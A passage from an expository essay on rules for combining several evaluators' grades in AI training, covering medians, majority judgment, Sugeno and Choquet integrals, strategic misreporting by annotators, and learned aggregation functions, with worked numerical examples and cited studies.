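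Continuity refers to distances, which an ordinal scale doesn't have. On a scale without end points, it can be replaced by the requirement that the result never falls when a grade rises, provided that the rule returns the common grade whenever all evaluators agree. Some such requirement is necessary, because the most frequent grade, with ties going to the lower one, is symmetric, internal and comparison meaningful, but can fall when a grade rises. For the grades 1, 2, 3, 3 the result is 3, but if the 1 becomes a 2, then 2 and 3 tie and the result drops to 2.

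If the developer doesn't want to treat all evaluators alike, more rules become available. Marichal proved that a continuous, comparison meaningful rule that gives $m$ whenever everyone gives $m$ must be a lattice polynomial, a rule built from minimum and maximum alone. (Yanovskaya had already proved this in 1989 for grades that can be any real number.) Every lattice polynomial has the form

$$F(x) = \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; \min_{i \in T} x_i,$$

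where $\mathcal{T}$ is a collection of groups of evaluators. An answer gets at least the grade $g$ if everyone in at least one of these groups gives it $g$ or more. For the median of five, the collection contains every group of three. A developer who wants a safety specialist to have a veto can keep only the groups that include the specialist. If the rule need not return a grade that everyone gives, Marichal's theorem leaves only constant rules and lattice polynomials whose results the developer has relabelled, possibly in reverse order.

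These theorems are about rules that have to work for any number of grades. Someone who only ever uses one five-point scale could instead write a table that gives a final grade for every combination of the evaluators' grades. For two evaluators there are $5^{25}$ such tables, about $3 \times 10^{17}$. For a scale without end points, Marichal and Mesiar count only four rules for two evaluators that satisfy the equation in the proof above: the first evaluator's grade, the second's, the lower of the two and the higher.

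The gaps between medians still have no meaning. The medians of A and B differ by 1 with the original numbers and by 7 with the relabelled ones. Medians, like other scores that carry only an order, are therefore better suited to picking the best of several samples than to training with the penalty.

### When evaluators use the scale differently

The median avoids Arrow's theorem because it compares one evaluator's grades with another's. If some evaluators are strict and others lenient, that comparison may be wrong. Suppose the five evaluators rank the answers as before, but three of them use the scale differently. Evaluator 1 is more generous and gives A a 5, B a 4 and C a 1. Evaluators 2 and 3 are stricter and give A a 3, B a 2 and C a 1. Evaluators 4 and 5 keep their grades.

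| Answer | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Evaluator 4 | Evaluator 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

B now has the higher median, although nobody has changed their ranking. If the scale is shared, people's opinions have changed and the new result is right. Otherwise, the median has changed because of a difference in how people use the scale.

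A developer who doubts that the scale is shared could ask for a rule whose verdicts stay the same under a separate relabelling $\phi_i$ for each evaluator. This requirement is far stronger, and every continuous rule that meets it either is constant or depends on one evaluator's grade alone. Kim proved this in 1990 for grades that can be any real number, after earlier work by Osborne, and Marichal extended it to other scales. According to Marichal and Mesiar, the result holds even without continuity if the scale has no end points. It resembles Arrow's dictator, for a similar reason. A lattice polynomial selects whose grade to return by checking which grades are higher. Separate relabelling can put any evaluator's grade above or below anyone else's, so the rule has to use the same evaluator's grade every time.

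The median therefore needs a common scale as much as the mean needs a common unit. Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *New directions in ordinal evaluation*, call the common scale a strong assumption. Clear descriptions of each grade should help people use the scale in the same way, as should giving everyone the same reference answers to grade.

*An axiomatic approach of the discrete Sugeno integral* (Marichal, 2000) describes how to construct a common scale in a related problem, where a university grades job candidates on research, teaching and an interview. The person in charge says what overall grade a candidate would deserve with top marks in two areas and a given mark in the third. For example, a candidate with top marks in teaching and the interview deserves the second-highest overall grade if their research is "good", and the third-highest if it is "satisfactory". The answers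 show which marks in different areas are equivalent. A developer could translate the grades of strict and lenient evaluators in the same way, but the comparison between people would then rest on the developer's judgment.

### Giving groups different weights

A lattice polynomial can respond to a divided group in only two ways. If some evaluators give an answer the top grade and all the others give it the bottom grade, the result is one extreme or the other. The Sugeno integral, which Sugeno introduced in his 1974 doctoral thesis, can also give a grade in between. It uses a capacity $\mu$, a function that assigns a weight to every group of evaluators and never gives a group less weight than any part of it. The weights are points on the same scale as the grades, with the lowest grade for the empty group and the highest for the whole group. The integral of a list of grades is

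$$S_\mu(x) = \max_{g} \; \min\big(g,\; \mu(\{i : x_i \ge g\})\big),$$

where $g$ runs over the grades on the scale. The evaluators who give an answer at least $g$ can secure it a final grade of $g$, or of their group's weight if that is lower. The result is the highest grade that any of these groups can secure.

Suppose the prompt in the running example is a medical question and evaluators 4 and 5 are doctors. The developer gives the two doctors together a weight of 4, the other three together a weight of 3, and all five together a weight of 5. With the original grades, evaluators 1, 2 and 3 give A a 4, but their weight limits them to 3, so A gets 3. All five give B at least 3, but the doctors give it 5 and their weight limits them to 4, so B gets 4. C gets 2. The ranking is B, A, C, whereas the median ranked them A, B, C.

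Each group's weight is a grade on the same scale, namely the final grade of an answer that everyone in the group considers perfect and everyone else considers worthless. Marichal (2000) shows that, under conditions like the earlier ones, a rule must be a Sugeno integral. The conditions are that the rule always returns the common grade when everyone agrees, is continuous, and is comparison meaningful under any relabelling applied to the grades and weights together.

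Two score lists are comonotonic if they never put two evaluators in opposite order. For any grade $g$, either the group who give the first answer at least $g$ contains the group who give the second at least $g$, or the reverse, so taking the higher of each evaluator's two grades creates no new group. The Sugeno integral of the combined list is therefore the higher of the two original integrals. Couceiro and colleagues report that this property, with two minor conditions, characterises the Sugeno integral.

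But the Sugeno integral, like the median, lets evaluators with no preference between two answers decide which ranks higher. Suppose three evaluators grade two answers. The first two evaluators give the first answer 2 and 4, and both give the second answer 3. The third gives both answers the same grade. If that grade is 1, the medians are 2 and 3, and the second answer wins. If it is 5, the medians are 4 and 3, and the first answer wins.

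Preferential independence requires that when some evaluators grade two answers equally, the order of the answers doesn't depend on what those equal grades are. A sum of utilities satisfies this condition because equal terms cancel. Marichal (2000) proves that a Sugeno integral satisfies it only if it copies a single evaluator's grade. The result holds even if the condition applies only to pairs of answers that just one evaluator grades differently. A developer who combines purely ordinal grades with a Sugeno integral therefore can't exclude the influence of indifferent evaluators without using only one evaluator's grades.

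### Majority judgment

The best-known practical method based on medians is majority judgment, which Balinski and Laraki (2007) presented in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*. Voters grade each candidate in words, such as "Great" or "Terrible". A candidate's majority-grade is the highest grade for which more than half of the voters give that grade or a higher one. With an odd number of voters this is the median, and with an even number it is the lower of the two middle grades. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) gives the democratic argument that a majority would reject any higher grade and at least half would object to any lower one.

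Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge : Don't Vote!*, argue that social choice theory should not have started from rankings. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) reports that Paris has used a version of their method, with four grades, for its participatory budget since 2020. Every project received at least 1,000 grades, whereas several had received fewer than a hundred votes under the old system.

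Medians often tie. A five-point scale has only five possible medians when the number of evaluators is odd, so among six answers at least two must tie. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) explains that majority judgment breaks a tie by removing one median grade from each tied candidate and comparing the majority-grades of what remains, repeating as necessary. Suppose a fourth answer, D, gets 4 from evaluators 1, 2 and 3, and 3 from evaluators 4 and 5. With the original grades, A and D both have a median of 4. Removing one 4 from each leaves A with 4, 4, 1, 1 and D with 4, 4, 3, 3. A's majority-grade is now 1 and D's is 3, so D wins.

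This is the right result, since two evaluators prefer D and nobody prefers A. The full procedure always respects a preference that nobody disputes, whereas the median alone sometimes doesn't. It also uses only the order of the grades. It doesn't contradict Orlov's theorem, because it compares whole sequences of grades, one grade at a time, and on a continuous scale no single number can represent such a comparison.

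*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes three alternatives by Fabre that adjust the median by up to half a grade, depending on the share $p$ of grades above the median and the share $q$ below. The simplest adds $p - q$. All three give A and D the same score because they use the share of grades below the median but not how low those grades are. Repeatedly removing medians therefore has an advantage in a small group of evaluators. Ties can still be useful for training. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that including a certain proportion of tied pairs improved a reward model trained on the same number of examples.

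Another objection is that a minority's grades can have no effect on the median. If three of the five evaluators give A a 4, its median is 4 however bad the other two think it is. A can then beat B even if everyone finds B at least acceptable. The tie-breaking procedure doesn't help, because it applies only when medians are equal. One reply is that the majority's preferred option doesn't always win under the median either. In the regraded table, three of the five evaluators prefer A, but B wins because the other two give it a 5 and evaluator 1 gives it a 4.

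Developers can reply better by using a different order statistic. The second-lowest grade is 1 for A and 3 for B, and using it protects any minority of two. But it also lets any two evaluators keep a good answer's score low, even if they misread the answer. How large a minority should have this power is a moral question that developers can't settle from the grades.

### The incentive to exaggerate

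Balinski and Laraki also claim in *Majority Judgment* that the method resists strategic manipulation and encourages honesty. It does better than the mean. In the running example, B has the higher average when everyone grades honestly. If evaluators 1 and 2 give A a 5 and B a 1, the averages become 3.2 for A and 3.0 for B, so A wins, as they prefer. Every point of exaggeration moves an average, so an evaluator who wants to influence the result has a reason to use only the ends of the scale.

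Suppose the median grade is 4 and an evaluator thinks that is too high. If they graded honestly, their grade is already below 4, and lowering it further doesn't change the median. They can move the median only by giving a grade above it, which would raise it. Evaluators therefore can't gain by grading dishonestly if their preferences over the final grade are single-peaked, meaning that they have a favourite final grade and like others less the further away they are on either side. Moulin established this kind of result in 1980, and *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* builds on it.

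The argument fails if evaluators care about which answer wins. In the regraded table, the medians are 3 for A and 4 for B. Evaluator 1 prefers A but gave B a 4. Changing that grade to a 1 lowers B's median to 2, so A wins. In training, evaluators have more reason to care about how the finished model behaves than about any single answer's grade. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule.

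*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies evaluators who misreport their comparisons to steer the trained policy. A method is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The paper shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single strategic evaluator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the evaluator pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

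Complete protection from manipulation can also reduce welfare. In the worst case, a strategyproof method for $k$ evaluators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, or a fifth with five evaluators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. In the first case, all the other voters may want something else, and in the second, both options may be worthless.

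Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit with a median and some extra assumptions. They assume that each evaluator's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as length or formality, and that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. Their method estimates each evaluator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result given the uncertainty in the estimates.

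Suppose the estimates are exact and the limits are symmetric around zero. The best policy then pushes each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of the median weight. This is equivalent to a majority vote on each feature, so no evaluator can gain by voting against their own preference. When the estimates are inexact, evaluators have a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each of them supplies more comparisons.

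They also prove that the policy approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of evaluators and comparisons grow. But this result depends on the median weight approaching the average weight, which it won't do if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If 60 percent of evaluators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34. The method then discourages the feature when it should encourage it, however many evaluators take part.

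A median does not protect against misreporting if evaluators want something else. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan study evaluators who report probabilities of preferring one answer to another and gain when the system adopts their report. Each evaluator then wants to be the median. In equilibrium they all report the same number, which can be any number regardless of their opinions. Another approach is to pay evaluators for honest reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions several such schemes, including the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. All these results concern what evaluators could gain from misreporting and don't show how often paid evaluators do it.

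Whoever collects the grades can manipulate the result even when every grade is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, trained models on the average judgments of small panels and changed only which people judged which items. They used people's past judgments to predict who would judge which items severely, and kept each person's workload and the size of each panel fixed. In one experiment on chatbot safety, with three people judging each answer, the share of new answers that the model marked as unsafe rose from 16 to 72 percent. In another split of the same data, it rose only from 0 to 5 percent. With ratings of danger in road videos, they could move the model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Medians of three grades are probably open to the same manipulation, since a collector can assign two severe people to a panel, which is enough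 to make its median severe.

### Averaged ratings in practice

By 2022, researchers usually compared text-generation systems by asking people to rate outputs from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) pointed out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging treats ordinal grades as cardinal utilities. They cite an earlier review in which 31 of 38 papers using such scales treated the steps between grades as equal, and only one gave a reason.

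They also show that rounding can reverse a preference even for one person whose steps are equal. Suppose this person rounds each utility up to the next whole number. A system whose texts are always worth 3 gets an average rating of 3. A system whose texts are worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half gets an average rating of 3.5, although its average utility is only 2.6.

They then tested the practice on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Ninety crowdworkers each read stories for five prompts. The researchers expected readers to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer people to the smallest model, and to have no preference between people and the largest model. Averaged ratings confirmed only two of these five expectations and placed the largest model significantly above the human writers. The same readers also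 estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another, and the average estimates confirmed all five. But readers judged single stories in the first method and whole systems in the second, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem a median of the same ratings would have solved.

Developers have since collected finer judgments, but they don't always use them. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the evaluators for Meta's Llama 3 could call the preferred answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". For training, the developers merged the first two grades and discarded the comparisons given either of the other two. This avoids having to decide how far apart the grades are, but it throws away data that people were paid to produce.

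Liu, Pan and colleagues propose using all the grades by giving each a number between 0 and 1. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate. They justify the numbers by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. To make this assumption plausible, they suggest telling evaluators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer that answer. The grades then have a common unit, so averaging them makes sense. But an evaluator who follows this instruction is predicting what other people prefer, and no longer reports how strong their own preference is.

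## Averages weighted by rank: the Choquet integral

If grades are comparable between evaluators in both level and unit, a developer can average them or choose from a large family of rules that lie between averages and order statistics. The Choquet integral expresses all of these rules in one formula. Like the Sugeno integral, it uses a capacity $\mu$ to give each group of evaluators a weight, but the weights are ordinary numbers, from 0 for the empty group to 1 for the whole group. A group's weight can be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' weights.

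To compute the integral, sort an answer's grades from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ and set $x_{(0)} = 0$. Then

$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(x_{(k)} - x_{(k-1)}\big)\, \mu\big(\{i : x_i \ge x_{(k)}\}\big).$$

The Choquet integral moves from zero to the highest score in steps, multiplies the size of each step by the weight of the group of evaluators whose scores reach that far, and adds the results. Suppose two evaluators, each with a weight of 0.3 alone and a weight of 1 together, give an answer the scores (3, 1). Both scores reach 1, so the first point counts in full. Only the first evaluator's score reaches 3, so the next two points count at 0.3 each, and the total is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. An answer with the scores (1, 3) also gets 1.6. The plain average would be 2 in both cases, so this capacity lowers an answer's total when the evaluators disagree. With these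 weights, the total is 0.7 times the lower score plus 0.3 times the higher one.

If every group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, the Choquet integral is an ordinary weighted average. At the other extreme, every group's weight is either 0 or 1. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) cites Murofushi and Sugeno's 1993 proof that these integrals are exactly the lattice polynomials, the family of minimum and maximum rules that includes the median. Each step of the sum counts in full while the group that reaches it has weight 1 and adds nothing afterwards, so the total is always one of the evaluators' grades. For the median of five evaluators, groups of three or more have weight 1. In the running example, three evaluators give A a 4, so A's total is 4. All five give B at least a 3 but only two give it a 5, so B's total is 3.

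### Independence among comonotonic lists

Weighted averages have a property that most Choquet integrals lack, which decision theorists call independence. If one list of scores $f$ ranks above another list $g$, then mixing both with any third list $h$ in the same proportions preserves their order, so $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h$ ranks above $\alpha g + (1-\alpha)h$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This property is unrelated to Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Doubling every score doesn't change a ranking by Choquet integrals, so mixing two lists equally with $h$ has the same effect on their order as adding $h$ to both.

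The lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 1.6. Adding (2, 0) to both gives (5, 1), which scores 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and (3, 3), which scores 3.0. This breaks the tie because the extra two points widen the disagreement in the first list and remove it from the second. The same addition can also reverse a ranking. The list (3.1, 1) scores 1.63, which is above (1, 3), but after the addition it scores 2.23, which is below (3, 3). Adding (1, 1) instead leaves the disagreements unchanged, and both of the original lists rise to 2.6.

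The list (2, 0) is comonotonic with (3, 1) but not with (1, 3), while (1, 1) is comonotonic with both. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, therefore required independence only when no two of the three lists put a pair of evaluators in opposite order. Comonotonic lists all receive the same weights, as Vourdas points out, and so do their sums. If the first evaluator's score is always at least as high as the second's, the integral is 0.3 times the first score plus 0.7 times the second, and a sum with fixed weights satisfies independence. For instance, (3, 1) also ties with (1.6, 1.6), and when (2, 0) is added to each, both score 2.2.

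Schmeidler's main subject was choice under uncertainty, where each position in a list stands for a possible state of the world and the capacity replaces probability. Many people would rather bet on a ball from an urn that is half red and half black than on one from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. Ordinary probabilities cannot explain it, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. A capacity can explain it by giving each colour a weight of 0.3.

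Schmeidler considered rankings that satisfy comonotonic independence, are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and do not treat everything as equal. He proved that for any such ranking there is a utility function for outcomes and exactly one capacity such that the Choquet integral of the utilities reproduces the ranking. He also discussed social welfare, where the positions in a list stand for people. Someone who accepts the conditions there has to use a Choquet integral but can still choose how much weight each group of people gets.

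Restricting independence to fewer cases doesn't always weaken it. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) examines the opposite of comonotonic independence, requiring independence only among lists that move in opposite directions. This is as strong as requiring it everywhere, so only weighted averages satisfy it. In *Comonotonic Independence*, Wakker, Erev and Weber tested how well comonotonic independence describes people's choices between gambles. The condition does better than full independence in the classic counterexamples to expected utility, but to the researchers' surprise it did no better in their more general set of choices. A developer who weights evaluators with a capacity is deciding what is fair, though, so the condition doesn't need to describe how people gamble.

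### More weight for the worst-off

If a group's weight depends only on its size, the rule treats all evaluators alike, and each grade's weight depends on its rank. A rule that gives lower grades at least as much weight as higher ones is a generalized Gini rule. *Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981) proposed these rules for judging the distribution of income. The best-known version gives a group of $k$ out of $n$ people the weight $(k/n)^2$. With five evaluators, the weights from the lowest grade to the highest are then 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The result equals the average grade multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It is also the expected value of the lower of two grades when two evaluators are drawn at random with replacement.

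The table applies this rule to the running example and to a further answer, E.

| Answer | Grades | Average | Median | Gini rule | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.08 | 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.32 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.16 | 1 |
| E | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 2.36 | 2 |

The average and the median both rank A above E, but the Gini rule ranks E first because evaluators 4 and 5 dislike A so much. This partly addresses the complaint that a median can ignore a minority. Unlike the second-lowest grade, the rule doesn't let any two evaluators set the score by themselves.

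Such rules also score each answer by the lowest weighted average it can get when the five weights are assigned to the evaluators in any order. More generally, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1994 that the Choquet integral for a convex capacity is the minimum of a set of weighted averages. A capacity is convex if two groups' weights never add up to more than the weight of their union plus the weight of their overlap. With a weight of 0.3 on each of two evaluators, the set contains every average that gives each of them between 0.3 and 0.7. A developer who can't decide how to weight two evaluators could therefore use this rule as a cautious compromise. In 1997, Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied how to measure inequality under uncertainty, where a coin toss can give two people equal prospects but very unequal results.

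A drawback of giving extra weight to the worst-off is that, as with the median, an evaluator who is indifferent between two answers can decide which ranks higher. This happens because that evaluator's grade affects the ranks of the other grades, and so their weights. With three evaluators, the Gini weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from the lowest grade to the highest. Suppose the first two evaluators give answer A grades of 2 and 5, and both give answer B a 3, while the third gives both answers the same grade. If that grade is 1, A scores 1.78 and B scores 1.89, so B wins. If it is 5, A scores 3.33 and B scores 3.22, so A wins.

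Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, under some standard conditions, only two kinds of rule ignore people who are indifferent between the options being compared and also show at least minimal concern for the worse-off. One kind ranks options by total utility, except perhaps where totals tie. The other gives absolute priority to the lowest grade, uses the second lowest to break ties, and so on. A developer who wants something in between has to let indifferent evaluators affect the ranking.

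### Comparing levels

Adding (2, 0) to every list means that the first evaluator scores every answer two points higher. In a weighted average, this raises all answers by the same amount and doesn't change their order. In the Choquet example with weights of 0.3, it turned a tie into a clear win for one answer. A developer who uses a Choquet integral therefore has to know whether the first evaluator is lenient or really likes the answers more.

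Comonotonic independence has the same difficulty, because deciding whether score lists are comonotonic requires comparable levels. Timonin (2016), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, discusses this difficulty for a buyer who judges cars by several criteria. To apply a rank-weighted rule, the buyer would have to say whether a car's colour is better than its fuel consumption. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by assuming that every position in a list has the same possible outcomes. Schmeidler's theorem, for example, assumes a single utility function for all states of the world or, in the social reading, for all people.

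In his 2018 paper, Timonin proves that conditions of this kind imply a common scale. If a developer applies them directly to evaluators' grades, the weights can change only where two evaluators' grades cross, because lists on the same side of the crossing are comonotonic. But a Choquet integral changes its weights where the two evaluators' utilities cross. If the weights change at all, the two crossings coincide only if equal grades stand for equal utilities. A developer who adopts comonotonic independence for raw grades therefore assumes that a 4 from one evaluator means the same as a 4 from another.

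### What a planner's choices reveal

Timonin drops the assumption of a common scale and starts from a planner who already ranks lists of outcomes, with one outcome for each person. The outcomes can differ in kind, such as medical care for one person and schooling for another. He first treated two people, in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015), and then any number. If the planner's ranking satisfies nine conditions and some technical assumptions, the Choquet integral can reproduce it using one capacity and a separate utility function for each person.

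An observer can tell from the planner's choices when the planner considers two people equally well off, because the planner's rate of exchange between them changes at that point. With weights of 0.3 again, the planner will take 0.3 of a point from the second person only if the first gains at least 0.7, as long as the first is better off. Once the first person is worse off, the planner will take 0.7 from the second if the first gains at least 0.3.

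If the rate never changes, there is nothing to find. The table shows what an observer can learn for different capacities with two people.

| Weight on each person alone | Planner's rule | What the choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.7 × lower utility + 0.3 × higher utility | Comparisons of level and unit |
| 0 and 0 | Lower utility | Comparisons of level only |
| 1 and 1 | Higher utility | Comparisons of level only |
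| 0.4 and 0.6 | Weighted average | Only each person's weight multiplied by their utility |

The last row is awkward because most people would use weighted averages. If the planner's true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, an observer can describe the same choices equally well with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, by halving the first person's utilities and tripling the second's. Each product of weight and utility stays the same, so the choices do too.

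With more than two people, Timonin calls two of them interacting if the planner's rate of exchange between them changes somewhere. People linked by a chain of interacting pairs form a group. Within a group, the planner's choices fix a common scale except for its zero point and unit. But each group can have its own zero point and unit, and changing one group's unit changes the weights of all groups. Suppose evaluators 1, 2 and 3 form one group and evaluators 4 and 5 another. An observer may be able to conclude that evaluator 1 counts for more than evaluator 2, but can't compare evaluator 1 with evaluator 4, even with more data from the same planner. If no pair interacts, Timonin notes, one can choose the capacity almost arbitrarily.

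Timonin's theorem for any number of people also requires their possible utilities to overlap. If the first person is better off than the second in every outcome, the planner never uses the weights for when the second is better off, so the planner's choices can't reveal them. The theorem also assumes that outcomes vary continuously. A developer with five-point grades could at best place one evaluator's 4 somewhere between two of another's grades.

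More importantly, a developer usually has no planner's ranking to start from, because the combined ranking is what the developer wants to find. If a trusted person ranked some score lists, Timonin's method could extract a common scale from those choices, but the scale would reflect that person's view of how the evaluators compare. Timonin writes only that the planner decides "as if" comparing people's utilities.

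### Learning the weights and the scale from data

Researchers have mostly assumed a common scale and learned only the capacity. One of Timonin's examples is a 2012 study by Li and colleagues of hotel ratings on Tripadvisor. Travellers gave hotels one to five stars overall and for criteria such as price and location. The researchers divided the travellers into groups, such as American business travellers and European families, and found the capacity that best predicted each group's overall ratings. They then used the capacities to identify which criteria mattered most to each group.

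The Shapley value measures a criterion's importance by how much weight it adds on average when it joins the others in a random order. The interaction index shows whether two criteria have more weight together than separately. In the example with two evaluators, each has a weight of 0.3 alone and the two have a weight of 1 together. Each evaluator therefore adds 0.3 if first and 0.7 if second, which gives a Shapley value of 0.5. The interaction index is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4.

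Timonin objects that the study treats four stars for location as the same level of satisfaction as four stars for cleanliness. Travellers may think this way, but they may also use stars only to compare one location with another. The study also assumes that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five. If either assumption is wrong, the fitted capacity can still predict ratings well, but conclusions about what matters to European families could be artefacts of the scale. The same problem would arise if a developer fitted a capacity to different people's grades and then claimed that each group of evaluators had a fair share of the influence.

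Psychologists have found that people can match levels on unrelated scales to some extent. Timonin takes an example from Daniel Kahneman, who asks how tall a man would have to be to match the precocity of a girl who could read at four. One answer is a height that is as unusual among men as reading at four is among children. A developer could similarly treat a strict evaluator's 3 and a lenient evaluator's 4 as equal if each grades only a tenth of answers higher. This assumes that both are equally satisfied with answers at that point in their own ranking, so it erases the difference if one of them really is harder to please.

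The alternative is to learn the scale and the capacity together, which is a much harder calculation. When the scale is known, the Choquet integral is linear in the weights, so each observed comparison, such as "this list ranks above that one", becomes a linear inequality. The capacities that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them also satisfies the inequalities. With the usual measures of error, a computer can then improve the fit step by step without getting stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

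When the utilities are also unknown, the formula multiplies one unknown by another, and this property disappears. Suppose the data require a weight times a utility to equal 1. A weight of 0.2 with a utility of 5 works, and so does a weight of 0.5 with a utility of 2. Their average, a weight of 0.35 with a utility of 3.5, doesn't work, because it gives 1.225. Timonin knew of only a few attempts to find the weights and utilities together, all with approximate methods and small examples. Non-convexity alone needn't stop a developer, since training a neural network is also non-convex and usually works well enough, but better computing can't recover weights that the choices don't determine.

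The number of weights is a separate obstacle. Five evaluators form 30 groups whose weights are unknown, and twenty evaluators form more than a million. Researchers often ignore interactions among more than two evaluators, which leaves a manageable 210 coefficients for twenty evaluators but excludes rules such as the median of five, which depends on interactions among larger groups.

### Learning the combining function directly

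Another option is to assume only that the overall score never falls when a component score rises, as Kitch and Shah (2026) do in *Learning What Evaluators Value*. Their components are criteria that a single evaluator rates, such as a hotel's location and cleanliness, and the data include the same evaluator's overall rating. They prove that weighted sums can approximate some monotone functions very poorly, even when products between criteria are added and each score is transformed.

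The method fits a monotone function to the ratings and penalizes its distance from the nearest weighted sum. It uses part of the data to choose the size of the penalty. A very large penalty gives a weighted sum, and a penalty of zero allows any monotone function. If the true function is a weighted sum, the expected error is at most a constant factor larger than that of ordinary linear regression. If it is some other monotone function, the error still approaches zero as data accumulate, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of criteria grows. With six criteria, halving the guaranteed error takes 64 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors.

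Kitch and Shah tested the method on 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, with six criteria per hotel. On the fifth of the reviews kept for testing, its squared error in predicting the overall rating was 0.217, which was 11.6 percent lower than linear regression's 0.245. Most of the remaining error was unavoidable for any method of this kind, because travellers who gave the same criterion scores often gave different overall ratings. Subtracting the error that the best monotone function for the test data would make leaves 0.013 for their method and 0.041 for linear regression, a reduction of 69 percent. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two changed the overall rating a lot, but raising it from four to five barely changed it.

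They found a different pattern in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating if the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 if they were at 3 or 4. A penalty of zero worked best on these data, and the weighted sum gave the worst predictions of all the versions tried. This is good evidence that human evaluators do more than add up criteria.

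This is much weaker evidence about how to combine different evaluators. Linear regression and the monotone method both learn from examples of the right overall score, which hotel guests and reviewers supply. When five people grade an answer to a prompt, they produce five grades but no overall score for the function to predict. A developer would have to ask someone to provide overall scores, and the function would then learn how that person weighs the others' grades.

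Kitch and Shah handle disagreement between reviewers by fitting one function to everybody and treating departures from it as noise. They estimate that about 16 percent of ICLR decisions would change if each reviewer's overall rating were replaced by the one the common function gives for the same criterion scores. The calculation assumes that the conference accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. Some departures are probably inconsistency, but others may reflect considered disagreement about what makes a good paper. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a reviewer can have valid reasons for departing from the norm.

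In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) study a setting closer to AI training. Ten language-model judges each scored answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. A learned function then predicted the score that a simulated person would give. The researchers created fourteen of these simulated people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, by giving a language model a description of each. They used 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and answers, and kept a fifth for testing.

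A small neural network explained 57.8 percent of the variation in the persona scores. A sum of separately learned curves, one for each judge, explained 57.5 percent, and the plain average of the judges explained 49.8 percent. Only the neural network can represent interactions between judges, so its lead of 0.3 percentage points over the sum of curves gives little reason to think that interactions mattered here. The gain over the plain average seems to come mostly from weighting and rescaling each judge. When the researchers distorted the judges' scales, for instance by making them harsher, the plain average lost up to 40 percent of its explanatory power, while the learned functions remained fairly stable. The functions could adjust to each judge's scale because they had persona scores to learn from.

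No human evaluators took part, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about how people judge answers. It also resolves disagreement between the personas by plain averaging. In the main experiment, each example carried the score of one persona drawn at random, and the training minimised squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so the function learned to estimate the equally weighted average of the fourteen personas' scores. When the researchers trained the function directly on that average, the share of variation explained by the sum of curves rose from 57.5 to 69.5 percent, as expected if the random draw had only added noise.

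## Evaluators who judge uncertain outcomes

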